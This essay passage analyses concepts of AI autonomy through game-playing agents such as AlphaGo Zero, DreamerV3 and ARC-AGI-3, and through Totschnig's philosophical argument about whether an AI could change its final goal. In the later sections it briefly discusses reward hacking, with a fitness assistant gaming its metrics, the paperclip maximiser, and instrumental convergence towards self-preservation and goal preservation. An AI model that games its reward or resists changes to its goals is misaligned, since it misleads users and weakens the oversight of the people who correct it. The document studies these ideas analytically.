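| Agent that learns reusable skills in a simulated playground | no | yes | no | no |
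| Evolved neural networks that search for novelty | yes | yes | no | no |
| Curiosity-driven agent (Pathak and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | yes |

The curiosity-driven agent got about 30% of the way through the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward except its own curiosity. It also learned to move around in VizDoom, a 3D shooting game. After training on the first Mario level, it did better on the second than an agent that started there from scratch. Ezenkwu and Starkey call the 30% impressive for a first attempt but say it needs improvement. They still rank the agent high on their scale, so a high rank does not require competence.

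No system showed self-recovery, but this is only weak evidence that the systems lacked the ability. Ezenkwu and Starkey point out that the game environments used for three of the four best systems were not flexible enough to test it.

Ezenkwu and Starkey applied their standard for domain-independence unevenly. The imitation learner worked in four environments, but they marked it down because it needed expert demonstrations in each. They judged that the Atari agent met the standard because it learned seven games with an unchanged algorithm. Yet that agent depended on each game's score, which a game designer had created to measure how well a player is doing. In both cases a person had supplied the information about what counts as success, and the difference is that the Atari scores existed before the research began.

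Ezenkwu and Starkey concede that the environments in which three of the systems proved general are closely related, in the signals the agents receive and in the scores they try to raise. A tennis game and a shooting game look different to a person, but the program handles each as a grid of coloured dots, a few buttons and a number to increase. Ezenkwu and Starkey's test involves an unknown domain and sensors suited to it, and switching to a second Atari game is a mild version of that test.

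The mark for self-identification of goals is also generous. Ezenkwu and Starkey credit the agent with identifying the goal of progressing through a Mario level, but the game's designer set that goal. The agent moved towards it without being told about it because its curiosity drew it to new scenery, which in Mario lies to the right, as does the end of the level. In a game won by guarding one spot, the same agent would presumably leave that spot, so it has no goal autonomy.

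A larger problem is that the four attributes measure different kinds of independence. Domain-independence concerns the designer's knowledge, while self-recovery mostly concerns doing without an operator or a repairer. Self-identification of goals points towards goal autonomy, even if the scoring does not require it. The Atari agent and the playground agent have one mark each, for different attributes, and the scheme gives no reason to call either of them more autonomous. It also gives no way to rank a machine that can repair itself but has a fixed goal against a curious machine that often breaks down, although a regulator would probably want to know which of the two it was dealing with.

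### The rewired ferrets

Ezenkwu and Starkey believe that one learning algorithm could in principle do all this. They cite an experiment in which researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes into the brain's pathway for hearing. After some time, the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound, processed visual input. Ezenkwu and Starkey conclude that the brain uses a single learning algorithm for different senses, and that an autonomous machine should have one too.

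The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that one region of the cortex can come to handle signals from a different sense. Two regions might process sensory signals the same way while other parts of the brain choose actions or form memories quite differently. The rest of the ferrets' brains and bodies also weren't blank slates.

Ezenkwu and Starkey (2020) come close to saying this themselves in a follow-up article. In *Technical Opinion*, they write that animals far exceed robots in autonomy because they are born with physical and intellectual capabilities. One of their examples is the moth, which evolved ears to detect bats and sounds to jam their sonar. These defenses evolved over tens of millions of years, and no individual moth worked out how to jam sonar. Russell and Norvig used the dung beetle's evolved routine as an example of a lack of autonomy, and by that standard the moth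 starts with a great deal of prior knowledge.

A more extreme example in the same article is *Trichoplax*, a tiny disc-shaped sea animal that coordinates its feeding without a nervous system. Ezenkwu and Starkey use it to show that such behaviour does not depend on large networks of neurons. They also say that every autonomous system, biological or artificial, must be able to learn, but they give no evidence that *Trichoplax* can.

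These examples weaken the case for starting with no knowledge. If animals are the model for autonomy, an autonomous machine can have a good deal of built-in knowledge. The museum robot had the wrong kind, because its floor plan was useful in only one building, unlike a moth's inherited knowledge, which is useful in any wood with bats.

### A single algorithm for a blank slate

The review ends with a list of research gaps. The most ambitious one to close is the lack of a single algorithm that would let an embodied *tabula rasa*, a robot with sensors and actuators but no prior knowledge, learn to succeed in different environments without human guidance. Ezenkwu and Starkey mention AlphaGo Zero (which they call "AlphaGo Low"), a program that learned Go from a blank slate, but Go is only one domain and playing it doesn't require a body.

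The strongest later candidate is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues presented in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (*Nature*, 2025). An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), describes the method in detail. DreamerV3 has three neural networks. The *world model* learns from experience to predict what each possible action will lead to, the critic estimates how good those outcomes are, and the actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn from sequences of about 15 steps generated by the world model, so the agent does much of its practice without acting in the real environment.

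DreamerV3 answers one objection in the 2020 article because it learns its own model of the environment. Ezenkwu and Starkey wrote that reinforcement learning with such a model was impractical in unknown places because a designer had to supply the model and keep it up to date. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different learning signals in turn, they found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what it had observed, and less on predicting rewards.

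Hafner and colleagues tested it on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, with the same main settings throughout. The tasks included Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots. The agent received images in some tasks and lists of numbers, such as joint positions, in others, and its actions ranged from pressing buttons to applying continuous forces. Moving between these tasks is much closer to a change of domain than moving between seven Atari games. A few choices still differed between groups, including network size and how often the agent trained on each piece of experience.

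Their best-known test was *Minecraft*, a building game that randomly generates a new world for each session. To find a diamond, a player must first obtain a series of other items, such as an iron pickaxe. All ten DreamerV3 agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human recordings to imitate or a sequence of lessons. An earlier agent, VPT, had also obtained diamonds, but it first learned from recordings of paid players and then needed 720 graphics processors for nine days, while DreamerV3 used one for the same length of time.

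The designers gave it some help. They used an easier setting for breaking blocks, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random finds it hard to hold a key down. They also rewarded it along a chain of 12 items that ends with the diamond, and the way DreamerV3 values the future shows how much this matters. It multiplies the value of a reward by 0.997 for every step of delay. The game runs at 20 steps a second, so a reward one minute away has a weight of

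0.997¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027

or about 3% of its full value. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, which is 24,000 steps, and at that distance the weight is zero for all practical purposes. An agent with these settings and a reward only for the diamond would have almost no reason to start. The earlier items mark out a trail, and it was people who knew the game who marked it.

Under Ezenkwu and Starkey's scoring, DreamerV3 would earn a mark for domain-independence and probably nothing else. Its rewards come from the tasks, and its exploration comes from a preference for varied actions, not from curiosity. It would therefore score the same as the 2013 Atari agent, although it handles a far wider range of tasks. Even the mark for domain-independence depends on whether their test applies to the algorithm or to the trained agent. The DreamerV3 algorithm carries over from Atari to Minecraft,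 but each agent is trained from scratch, and Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model for all domains to future work.

DreamerV3 also learns slowly. Scientific American (2025) reported that it takes about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, whereas expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. However, the human players had spent years learning about objects and tools before they played the game.

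A later paper, *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025), adds an intrinsic reward and two other improvements to an agent with a world model. It finds that the three changes help the agent learn from less experience on Atari games, simulated robots and a 2D survival game. Curiosity serves here as an aid to learning, a more modest role than Ezenkwu and Starkey had in mind.

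The other paper, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), describes Dreamer 4, an agent that starts from human data rather than a blank slate. It is the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data, without playing the game during training. It learns to imitate recordings of paid human players, then improves by reinforcement learning inside its own world model. During the test, a series of prompts guides it through the intermediate tasks. By Ezenkwu and Starkey's standards this is a step backwards, since they wrote that methods which lean on imitation "cannot yield true autonomy". But the approach may be useful for expensive robots, which could make their early mistakes inside the world model instead of risking damage from real falls.

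### Metrics and simulators

Ezenkwu and Starkey also noted that nobody had metrics for their attributes, and admitted that good ones were hard to devise. The yes-or-no marks in their table show the difficulty, because they record whether a system has domain-independence but not how different the domains were. NIST's framework already had metrics for its three axes, but those measure missions, surroundings and human involvement. The information measures that Albantakis and Ingel and colleagues tried out in 2021 and 2022 have a unit, though it does not correspond to any of the four attributes. Safety researchers in 2026 have several ways to measure what AI agents do without help, but that is also a different quantity. An obvious first step would be to count the changes a designer has to make when a system moves to a new domain. For DreamerV3, these would include changes to the reward, the network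 size and the amount of training per step.

The remaining gap concerns simulators. Researchers train most agents in simulation because trial-and-error learning takes too long on a physical robot. Ezenkwu and Starkey objected that the simulators were much simpler than the real world, so success in simulation did not imply success outside it. They asked for simulators as difficult as the real world.

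Since then, researchers have begun to let the machine learn the simulator. According to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, earlier world models of Minecraft changed the item in the player's hand or added buildings that nobody had built, while Dreamer 4's model is the first to simulate a wide range of the game's objects and rules accurately. Minecraft is richer than an Atari game, but it is still a world of cubes that programmers designed. *DreamerNav* applies the approach to robots navigating buildings where things move, and cites earlier work in which world models worked in real deployments. Navigating a building falls well short of the 2019 test, in which somebody would hand the same robot a hoe and send it into the garden.

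## Game-playing systems as a test: what the designer still supplies

A robot may fail to weed a garden because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it has a loose wheel. Games remove most complications of this kind, which makes it easier to see what a designer put into a machine. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and compete to surround more territory. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program starts with a neural network that "knows nothing about the game of Go". This fairly describes the network's random starting values, but people chose the network's shape to fit a Go board, and the network is only one part of the program.

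### How AlphaGo Zero learns

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the full account. The network takes in the current position and the ones just before it, and produces two outputs, both worthless at first. One is a probability P for each possible move, which is a guess at how promising the move is. The other is a value between −1 and 1, which predicts whether the player to move will lose or win.

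The second part of the program is a search that looks ahead. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play into the future. At every step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, and U is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried:

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

N is the number of times the search has tried this move, "total visits" is the number of times it has tried any move from the same position, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose one move has a P of 0.4 and nine tries, while another has a P of 0.1 and no tries. Without the factors they share, their bonuses are 0.04 and 0.1, so the search will try the second move next unless the first has a clearly higher Q.

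When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages for every move that led there. The simulations take about 0.4 seconds, after which the program favours the move it has tried most often. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.

Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its value estimates are closer to the actual game results. The search usually finds better moves than the network would on its own, so training on those moves improves the network. Each improvement in the network then makes the next search stronger.

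In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A second, larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started from human games, by 89 to 11.

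AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. It learned ladders late, though human beginners learn this kind of capturing sequence early. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences, then shifted to variations that professionals had not known.

### What AlphaZero and MuZero left out

Silver and colleagues listed the Go knowledge they had supplied, meaning anything someone would have to replace for the program to learn a different game of the same general type. The program had the complete rules, which its search used to work out the position after each imagined move. It had a scoring method and a network built for a 19-by-19 grid. It also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing important, so each position could serve as eight training examples.

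Their next program, AlphaZero, had less help. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. They dropped the rotations and reflections, which don't work in chess because pawns only move forward. They also stopped tuning the search for each game, apart from scaling some random noise to the usual number of legal moves.

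AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It evidently did not need the symmetries to play Go well, but the Go match does not show how much they had helped AlphaGo Zero, because AlphaZero also trained on twice as many positions at each step.

AlphaZero's search still relied on the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which keeps the search but looks ahead using a model it has learned. MuZero converts the board or the Atari screen into an internal summary, then uses that summary to predict the results of its choices. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in the three board games and surpassed the best earlier results on Atari games, whose rules it was never given.

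MuZero still depends on the rules of the game, but they are in its environment rather than in the agent. It needs real games to learn from, and the software that runs those games enforces the rules and reports the result. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, MuZero is more autonomous than AlphaZero because it has to learn from experience what the designers built into AlphaZero.

### Marcus's objection

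The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the claims about learning from nothing were overstated. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in representations, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*, though it would need some *a*, as Marcus points out using the no-free-lunch theorems. AlphaGo Zero had plenty of all three. DeepMind's programmers gave it the tree search, the rules, the structure of the board, and network layers that recognise a pattern wherever it appears. Their co-author Fan Hui was a former European Go champion. Marcus concludes that the program demonstrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

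He compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no search and no rules. If that program could not have mastered Go, he argues, AlphaGo Zero's success must be due partly to its extra built-in structure. But he had no results for the Atari program on Go, and only suspected that DeepMind had tried it and not reported the failure.

DeepMind's own measurements are better evidence of what the designers contributed. Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same set of self-play games. A newer type of network raised the program's Elo rating by over 600 points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Using one network to predict both moves and results added roughly another 600. Because all four networks learned from the same games, these gains came from the designers' choices.

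The search mattered even more. The fully trained network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead and 5,185 when it used the search. AlphaGo Master, which used human games and hand-made features, was rated 4,858. The system could therefore do without human examples, but it still needed a search method that people had invented. The gap between the network's two ratings probably understates the search's contribution, because the network had learned everything it knew by copying the search.

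The usual reply is that none of this machinery is specific to Go. The newer type of network came from research on recognising images, and the same search works for chess and shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. This fits the "bitter lesson" that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described in a 2019 essay. As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it, the biggest advances come from general methods with a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge.

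MuZero is also some evidence against Marcus's prediction that a system for both video games and board games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's programs had. MuZero did need an additional part, the learned model, but fewer facts about any particular game.

Marcus's point about flexibility is harder to answer. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, or try to lose, without learning the game again. Marcus expected that AlphaZero might need retraining from scratch for either. Its algorithm is general in that a designer can reuse it for another game, but the trained program is not general in this way. The same ambiguity made it hard to give DreamerV3 a mark for domain-independence.

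### Discounting skill for practice and knowledge

A person who played five games of Go a day for fifty years would play about 91,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played more than fifty times as many in three days. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, needing that much practice does not make a machine less autonomous, so a designer can make a machine more autonomous by replacing a page of advice with a million practice games.

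François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to giving full credit for either. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (what it had at the start), its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it already knows. By supplying unlimited priors or experience, a developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any one task even if it can't cope with anything else. Chollet's exact formula uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it took.

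Suppose two programs reach the same standard at chess after 1,000 games, but the first started with a book of openings and the second did not. The second would score higher on Chollet's measure. A third program that also started without a book but needed a million games to reach that standard would score lower than the second, although Russell and Norvig's definition gives no reason to call it less autonomous.

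Chollet also asks whether a task is new to the developer as well as to the system. In almost every game, a chess program soon reaches a position it has never encountered. Its developer has not seen that position either, but knew the program would play chess and could choose a suitable search method and representation. The program's success may then reflect the developer's foresight, just as a clock that changed time zones on schedule would reflect its manufacturer's. To rule this out, a tester has to set a task that the developer could not have prepared for.

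### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games, is an attempt to build such a test. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. The game's designer has already fixed the goal, so working it out is not goal autonomy.

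The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and move as wholes. People have this knowledge early in life, so it is reasonable for a machine to start with it too. To control for experience, ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes and compares them with a human baseline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the project, treats a player that needs fewer actions as a more efficient learner.

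Keeping some games unpublished prevents a developer from preparing for those specific games, but the developer can still prepare for games of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that the project's earlier puzzle collections became vulnerable as training data began to target them directly.

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, showed how much a designer can do with knowledge of the genre. Their program, which had no training, kept track of the game states it had reached and systematically explored the remaining options. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in six preview games, far more than the best language models of the time. A good score on levels completed is therefore weak evidence that the machine has learned anything, which is one reason to count actions as well.

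### The same model in two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest language model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on a set of unpublished games was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. As a game goes on, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses a long conversation when it no longer fits. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts:

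| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One reading is that OpenAI's engineers supplied the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The engineers knew which model they were building for and could compensate for its weaknesses. In the Standard harness, the model has to decide for itself what to remember, and ARC Prize believes a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way.

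The other reading is that the adapter is simply a memory. Its features, as ARC Prize describes them, do not concern the rules or goals of any game, and they would also help in a long programming session. The members of the public who set the human baseline remembered their reasoning between moves. A person who forgot it and had only a notepad would probably score badly too, and restoring their memory would not teach them the game.

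The second reading is more convincing about designer knowledge. By DeepMind's standard for AlphaGo Zero, the adapter contains no knowledge of the task, because a different game would not require replacing any of it. It is built-in structure in Marcus's sense, like AlphaGo Zero's search, but very general. The first reading matters more for comparing models. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that had run in the Standard harness.

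With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. The organization does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games are small, predictable worlds with fixed goals.

### Whether human text counts

Counting actions controls for Astra's experience inside a game, but not for the human writing it had trained on beforehand, which included a large part of the internet. The human players also had earlier experience, but they had read far less.

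Under Russell and Norvig's definition, it matters whether this training counts as the machine's experience or its designer's knowledge. The model learned from text that OpenAI's engineers did not write and could have read only a small fraction of, which favors counting it as experience. But the engineers selected the text, and the model did not acquire it by acting and observing the results. The distinction matters less under Chollet's measure, because he discounts both experience and designer's knowledge.

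Astra's training text describes many mazes, keys and locked doors, though presumably not the unpublished games themselves. The notes Astra kept during play were in a compact shorthand that resembles computer code. AlphaGo Zero's designers could list in four points the knowledge of Go they had given it, but nobody could write such a list for Astra.

According to Physics World, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI what people already know leaves its deepest question unanswered, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human data also limits what a machine can achieve. An agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, and it would have had to test its beliefs against the world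 to correct this, because reading more from the period would not have helped.

AlphaGo Zero provides some support for this. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate strong human players. This network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can easily play millions of games and the rules determine who won. Silver and Sutton accept that game-playing programs of this type never extended to open-ended problems, and that human data gave language models their breadth.

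Silver and Sutton's own example of the new approach combines human data with experience. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated another 100 million itself. People therefore supplied about 0.1% of the proofs, but their influence may have been much larger, since the first proofs determined where the program started looking. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog, for example, learns everything from experience, but much of that experience is of people.

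Pretraining is probably best treated as prior knowledge for any later task, even though the model learned it. Astra brings a lot of other people's knowledge to a new game and then learns the game from very little experience. AlphaGo Zero started with almost no knowledge of how to play well and needed millions of games. AlphaGo Zero is therefore more autonomous if autonomy means doing without knowledge supplied in advance, but Astra is more autonomous if it means coping with a task the designer did not foresee, because AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

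*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a reply to Silver and Sutton, agrees that agents should learn more from acting in the world, but warns that an agent can adapt without learning what its designers intended. This problem arises from the reward. Silver and Sutton imagine a user who asks an assistant for help getting fitter, with the assistant's reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt, this assistant might raise its score by a trick, such as sending its user to the shops for one item at a time.

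Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's satisfaction adjust the reward over time, but concede that this would not guarantee a perfect match with what people want. AlphaGo Zero's designers could avoid this problem because the rules of Go define winning. For a goal such as fitness, someone other than the agent still has to decide what counts as success in Silver and Sutton's design.

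## Full autonomy as the ability to change one's final goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) reserves the term "full autonomy" for an agent that can decide its own goal or principle of action, including its final goal. A fitness assistant that could decide for itself what counts as success would come close to what many philosophers mean by autonomy.

Totschnig finds the engineers' use of the term autonomy "oddly weak". They call a self-driving car autonomous because it needs no human guidance, but it has only solution autonomy, since someone else has decided that it should drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. An agent that is autonomous in Kant's sense has goal autonomy, which means that it gives itself the law. Totschnig's example is an agent that decides for itself to pursue knowledge or justice.

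Totschnig claims only that a fully autonomous machine is possible, not that anyone could build one today. His definition matters outside philosophy because proposals to ban fully autonomous AI cite his paper, and an ISO definition of autonomy is also based on the ability to change goals.

### The finality argument

Most writers on the long-term risks of AI, according to Totschnig, believe that a rational machine would never change its final goal. He attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, among others, and calls their reasoning the finality argument. It runs roughly as follows:

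1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal. Without one, it would do nothing or act arbitrarily.
2. It judges every action by its current final goal, including the action of changing that goal.
3. Changing the goal would reduce its chances of achieving that goal.
4. No higher goal could justify the change, because the final goal is by definition the highest.
5. Therefore, a rational agent will never change its final goal.

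Suppose a machine's final goal is to preserve old books, and it expects to save a million of them. It could rewrite itself so that its goal is to compose music instead. It would then expect to write 500 symphonies and save only the thousand books it needed for research. The machine compares these futures by the number of books saved, because that is its goal when it makes the decision. The symphonies don't add to that number, so the machine keeps its original goal.

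In the language of decision theory, the machine has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a score. If V is the proposed replacement and E stands for the expected value, the machine keeps U as long as

E[U | keep U] > E[U | switch to V]

U appears on both sides because the machine uses its present standard to judge even a future in which it would have a different one. The inequality usually holds, since a machine trying to save books will normally save more of them than one that isn't.

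But Premise 3 is only a rule of thumb, because it can fail if other people care what the machine's goal is. If a rich music lover promised to rescue two million books on condition that the machine took up composing, the machine would serve its current goal best by giving that goal up. This exception doesn't help Totschnig much, though, because the machine would still be acting on the goal its designer gave it.

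The finality argument inspires both fear and hope. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI whose final goal is to make paper clips improves itself until it is far more capable than any human, keeps its goal throughout, and turns the entire universe into paper clips. The hope is that an AI whose final goal is to serve humanity would keep that goal just as persistently.

### Two inconclusive objections

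Totschnig begins with two objections to which he thinks the argument's defenders have plausible replies. One is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, so machines should be able to as well. For example, a woman who has devoted her life to a political cause may give it up for her family. Defenders reply that she never had a truly final goal, only a jumble of instincts and influences from evolution and society, and that a different one became stronger. Engineers, they argue, can instead give a machine a single, well-defined utility function.

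The other objection is that refusing ever to reconsider one's goals seems unintelligent. The physicist Max Tegmark has suggested that a tendency to change goals may increase with intelligence, and anyone who wanted to turn the universe into office supplies would seem mad. Bostrom replies that a machine may think very differently from a human and might value what people call obstinacy as consistency.

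Totschnig agrees that people should not project human quirks onto machines. But he points out that human intelligence is the only kind anyone knows well, so it is hard to tell the quirks from the features every intelligent agent would share. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's paper, suspects that the discussion has become a search for the right human self-image to project onto future AI, and asks whether this is a sensible aim.

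### Imperfect agents and the rules of rationality

Other critics attack the finality argument without relying on a view about human psychology. Dennis (2020), a computer scientist, replied to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She points out that no machine can predict the results of its actions perfectly, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. A machine that would never knowingly change its utility function might therefore do so by mistake.

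The book-preserving machine might damage its utility function by mistake while tidying its memory. Its goal would then change, but this would no more be self-government than a change in a person's character after a blow to the head.

Dennis also doubts that advanced AI will simply maximise a utility function. A machine short of time may settle for a good action it can find quickly, and a cautious one may prefer a small, safe gain to a larger but riskier one. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state that the machine either achieves or does not, so the goal would be *enough* paper clips, not as many as possible. Dennis argues that such machines might sometimes deliberately change their utility functions. The finality argument barely applies to them, since it assumes that the agent always picks the action that scores best by its current goal.

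*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) questions whether abandoning a goal is irrational. It targets one part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, summarises as the idea that a wide range of ends have common means, such as self-preservation, acquiring resources and preserving one's desires. The paper distinguishes means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Means-rationality requires the machine to take the means to goals it has. Once it has abandoned books for music, it no longer has the goal of saving books, so it is not neglecting any means it ought to take.

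One reply is that the machine decides whether to switch while it still cares about books. If it always takes the action with the highest expected score, it will not switch. The timing argument may still show that rationality does not *require* an agent to keep its goals, but it does not give the agent a motive to change them.

### What a goal means

Totschnig's main objection is to the finality argument's assumption that an agent's final goal is entirely separate from its understanding of the world. On this assumption, a machine could learn any number of facts without any effect on its goal. Totschnig argues that a machine's understanding of the world affects both what its goal means and whether the machine considers that goal valid.

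His main example of a change in meaning comes from the philosopher Steve Petersen. As Bostrom's AI turns the universe into paper clips, it will eventually use up all the paper and all the people who could clip it. The AI then has to decide whether a bent piece of wire that can never clip anything is still a paper clip. If it decides that the wire is not, it has a reason to stop well before the paper and people run out.

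A designer could try to avoid the question by specifying the alloy, shape and size of the objects without mentioning their purpose. Petersen thought this might keep the goal's meaning fixed. Totschnig disagrees because even the metre is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and the second, and these terms depend on scientific theories that could be wrong.

People would face a similar problem if they had to carry out an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. They could take the instruction as its writers understood it, but then nobody could carry it out. Or they could ask what the writers would have meant if they had known modern chemistry, which would take a lot of guesswork. Lawyers have long argued about whether to read constitutions in the first way or the second.

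Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paper clip AI is "unfounded", but these examples show only that a learning machine may come to understand its goal differently, not that the result would be harmless. An AI that insisted on usable paper clips could still turn everything into stationery except for some paper and enough people to use it.

It is also doubtful that reinterpreting a goal amounts to choosing one. A judge who decides whether an old law about carriages applies to cars has some freedom, but she does not make a new law. Similarly, if the paper clip AI discovers that it has been counting hairpins and stops, it has corrected an error about its goal without adopting a new one. Totschnig argues that reinterpretation is full autonomy "for all practical purposes", because nobody can predict where it will lead. That unpredictability is a good reason for caution, but it does not show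 that the AI governs itself, since the weather is unpredictable too.

### Ontological crises

The case for calling reinterpretation a choice is stronger when a machine's old goal does not determine how it should be applied in a new picture of the world. In a passage that Totschnig quotes, Bostrom calls this an ontological crisis. The AI goes through something like a scientific revolution and discovers that its earlier ways of thinking about values "were based on confusions and illusions".

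Suppose a hospital machine's goal is to maximise its patients' "vital force", which people once believed kept living things alive. The machine's first model of the world includes a number for each patient's vital force, and its utility function U takes these numbers as inputs. The machine later adopts a better model, which contains cells, hormones and blood pressure but no vital force, so U no longer has any inputs.

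To continue, the machine needs a translation φ that turns each state *s* of the new model into a state of the old one. It can then score the new state as

new score of *s* = U(φ(*s*))

One translation might equate vital force with body temperature, and another with the patient's life expectancy. Under the first, the machine would count a fever as an improvement. It can't determine which translation is right by learning more about cells, because its old goal was not about cells. It could stop, ask the hospital's staff, or choose a translation by some rule, such as picking the one that would change its past decisions the least.

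If the designers supplied that rule, they indirectly chose the new goal as well. Otherwise, the machine has to decide part of its goal for itself. This goal autonomy is limited because the machine is choosing among interpretations of a goal that someone gave it, so its goal after the crisis will probably stay close to the original.

Bostrom hopes for an AI whose final value stays essentially the same while its understanding of that value improves. He accepts that the mature AI may understand the value quite differently from its programmers, though not in a hostile way, and says it is an open question how to build such an AI. Totschnig thinks this hope is misplaced because people cannot predict the worldview of an AI more intelligent than themselves. The two agree that a goal's meaning can shift, and differ mainly over whether designers could keep the shift within safe limits.

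### Whether a goal is valid

Totschnig considers his argument about validity "incontrovertible". He argues that a general AI, one that develops a general understanding of the world and of itself, would understand what goals are and what its own goal means. It would know that a goal has force only if it serves some value or principle, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised.

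Philosophers disagree about where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason, an agent's evolution and its subjective will. He argues that on any of these views, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values through the relevant source.

But knowing that goals can be questioned does not by itself give an agent a motive to drop its own. A historian who is not religious may know which foods a religion forbids, and why, and still eat them. Similarly, an AI could know that people consider paper clips pointless without paper and keep making them. To change its goal, it would also have to care whether the goal was justified. Most people do care about this, at least sometimes, but Totschnig does not show that every general intelligence would.

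His claim that goals get their force from values fits instrumental goals better than final ones. A student may want to pass an exam to become a doctor, and lose interest in the exam if she decides against medicine. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake. If the AI wants paper clips only because it values tidy offices, tidy offices are its final goal, and the finality argument applies to that goal instead.

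Dennis describes a machine whose top goal is to serve humanity and which adopts temporary goals, such as making paper clips, to do so. When there are enough paper clips, the machine picks something else that people need. The top goal stays fixed, so Totschnig would probably deny that this machine is fully autonomous. Dennis is less sure, since a machine that took up and dropped so many goals would seem fully autonomous to many people.

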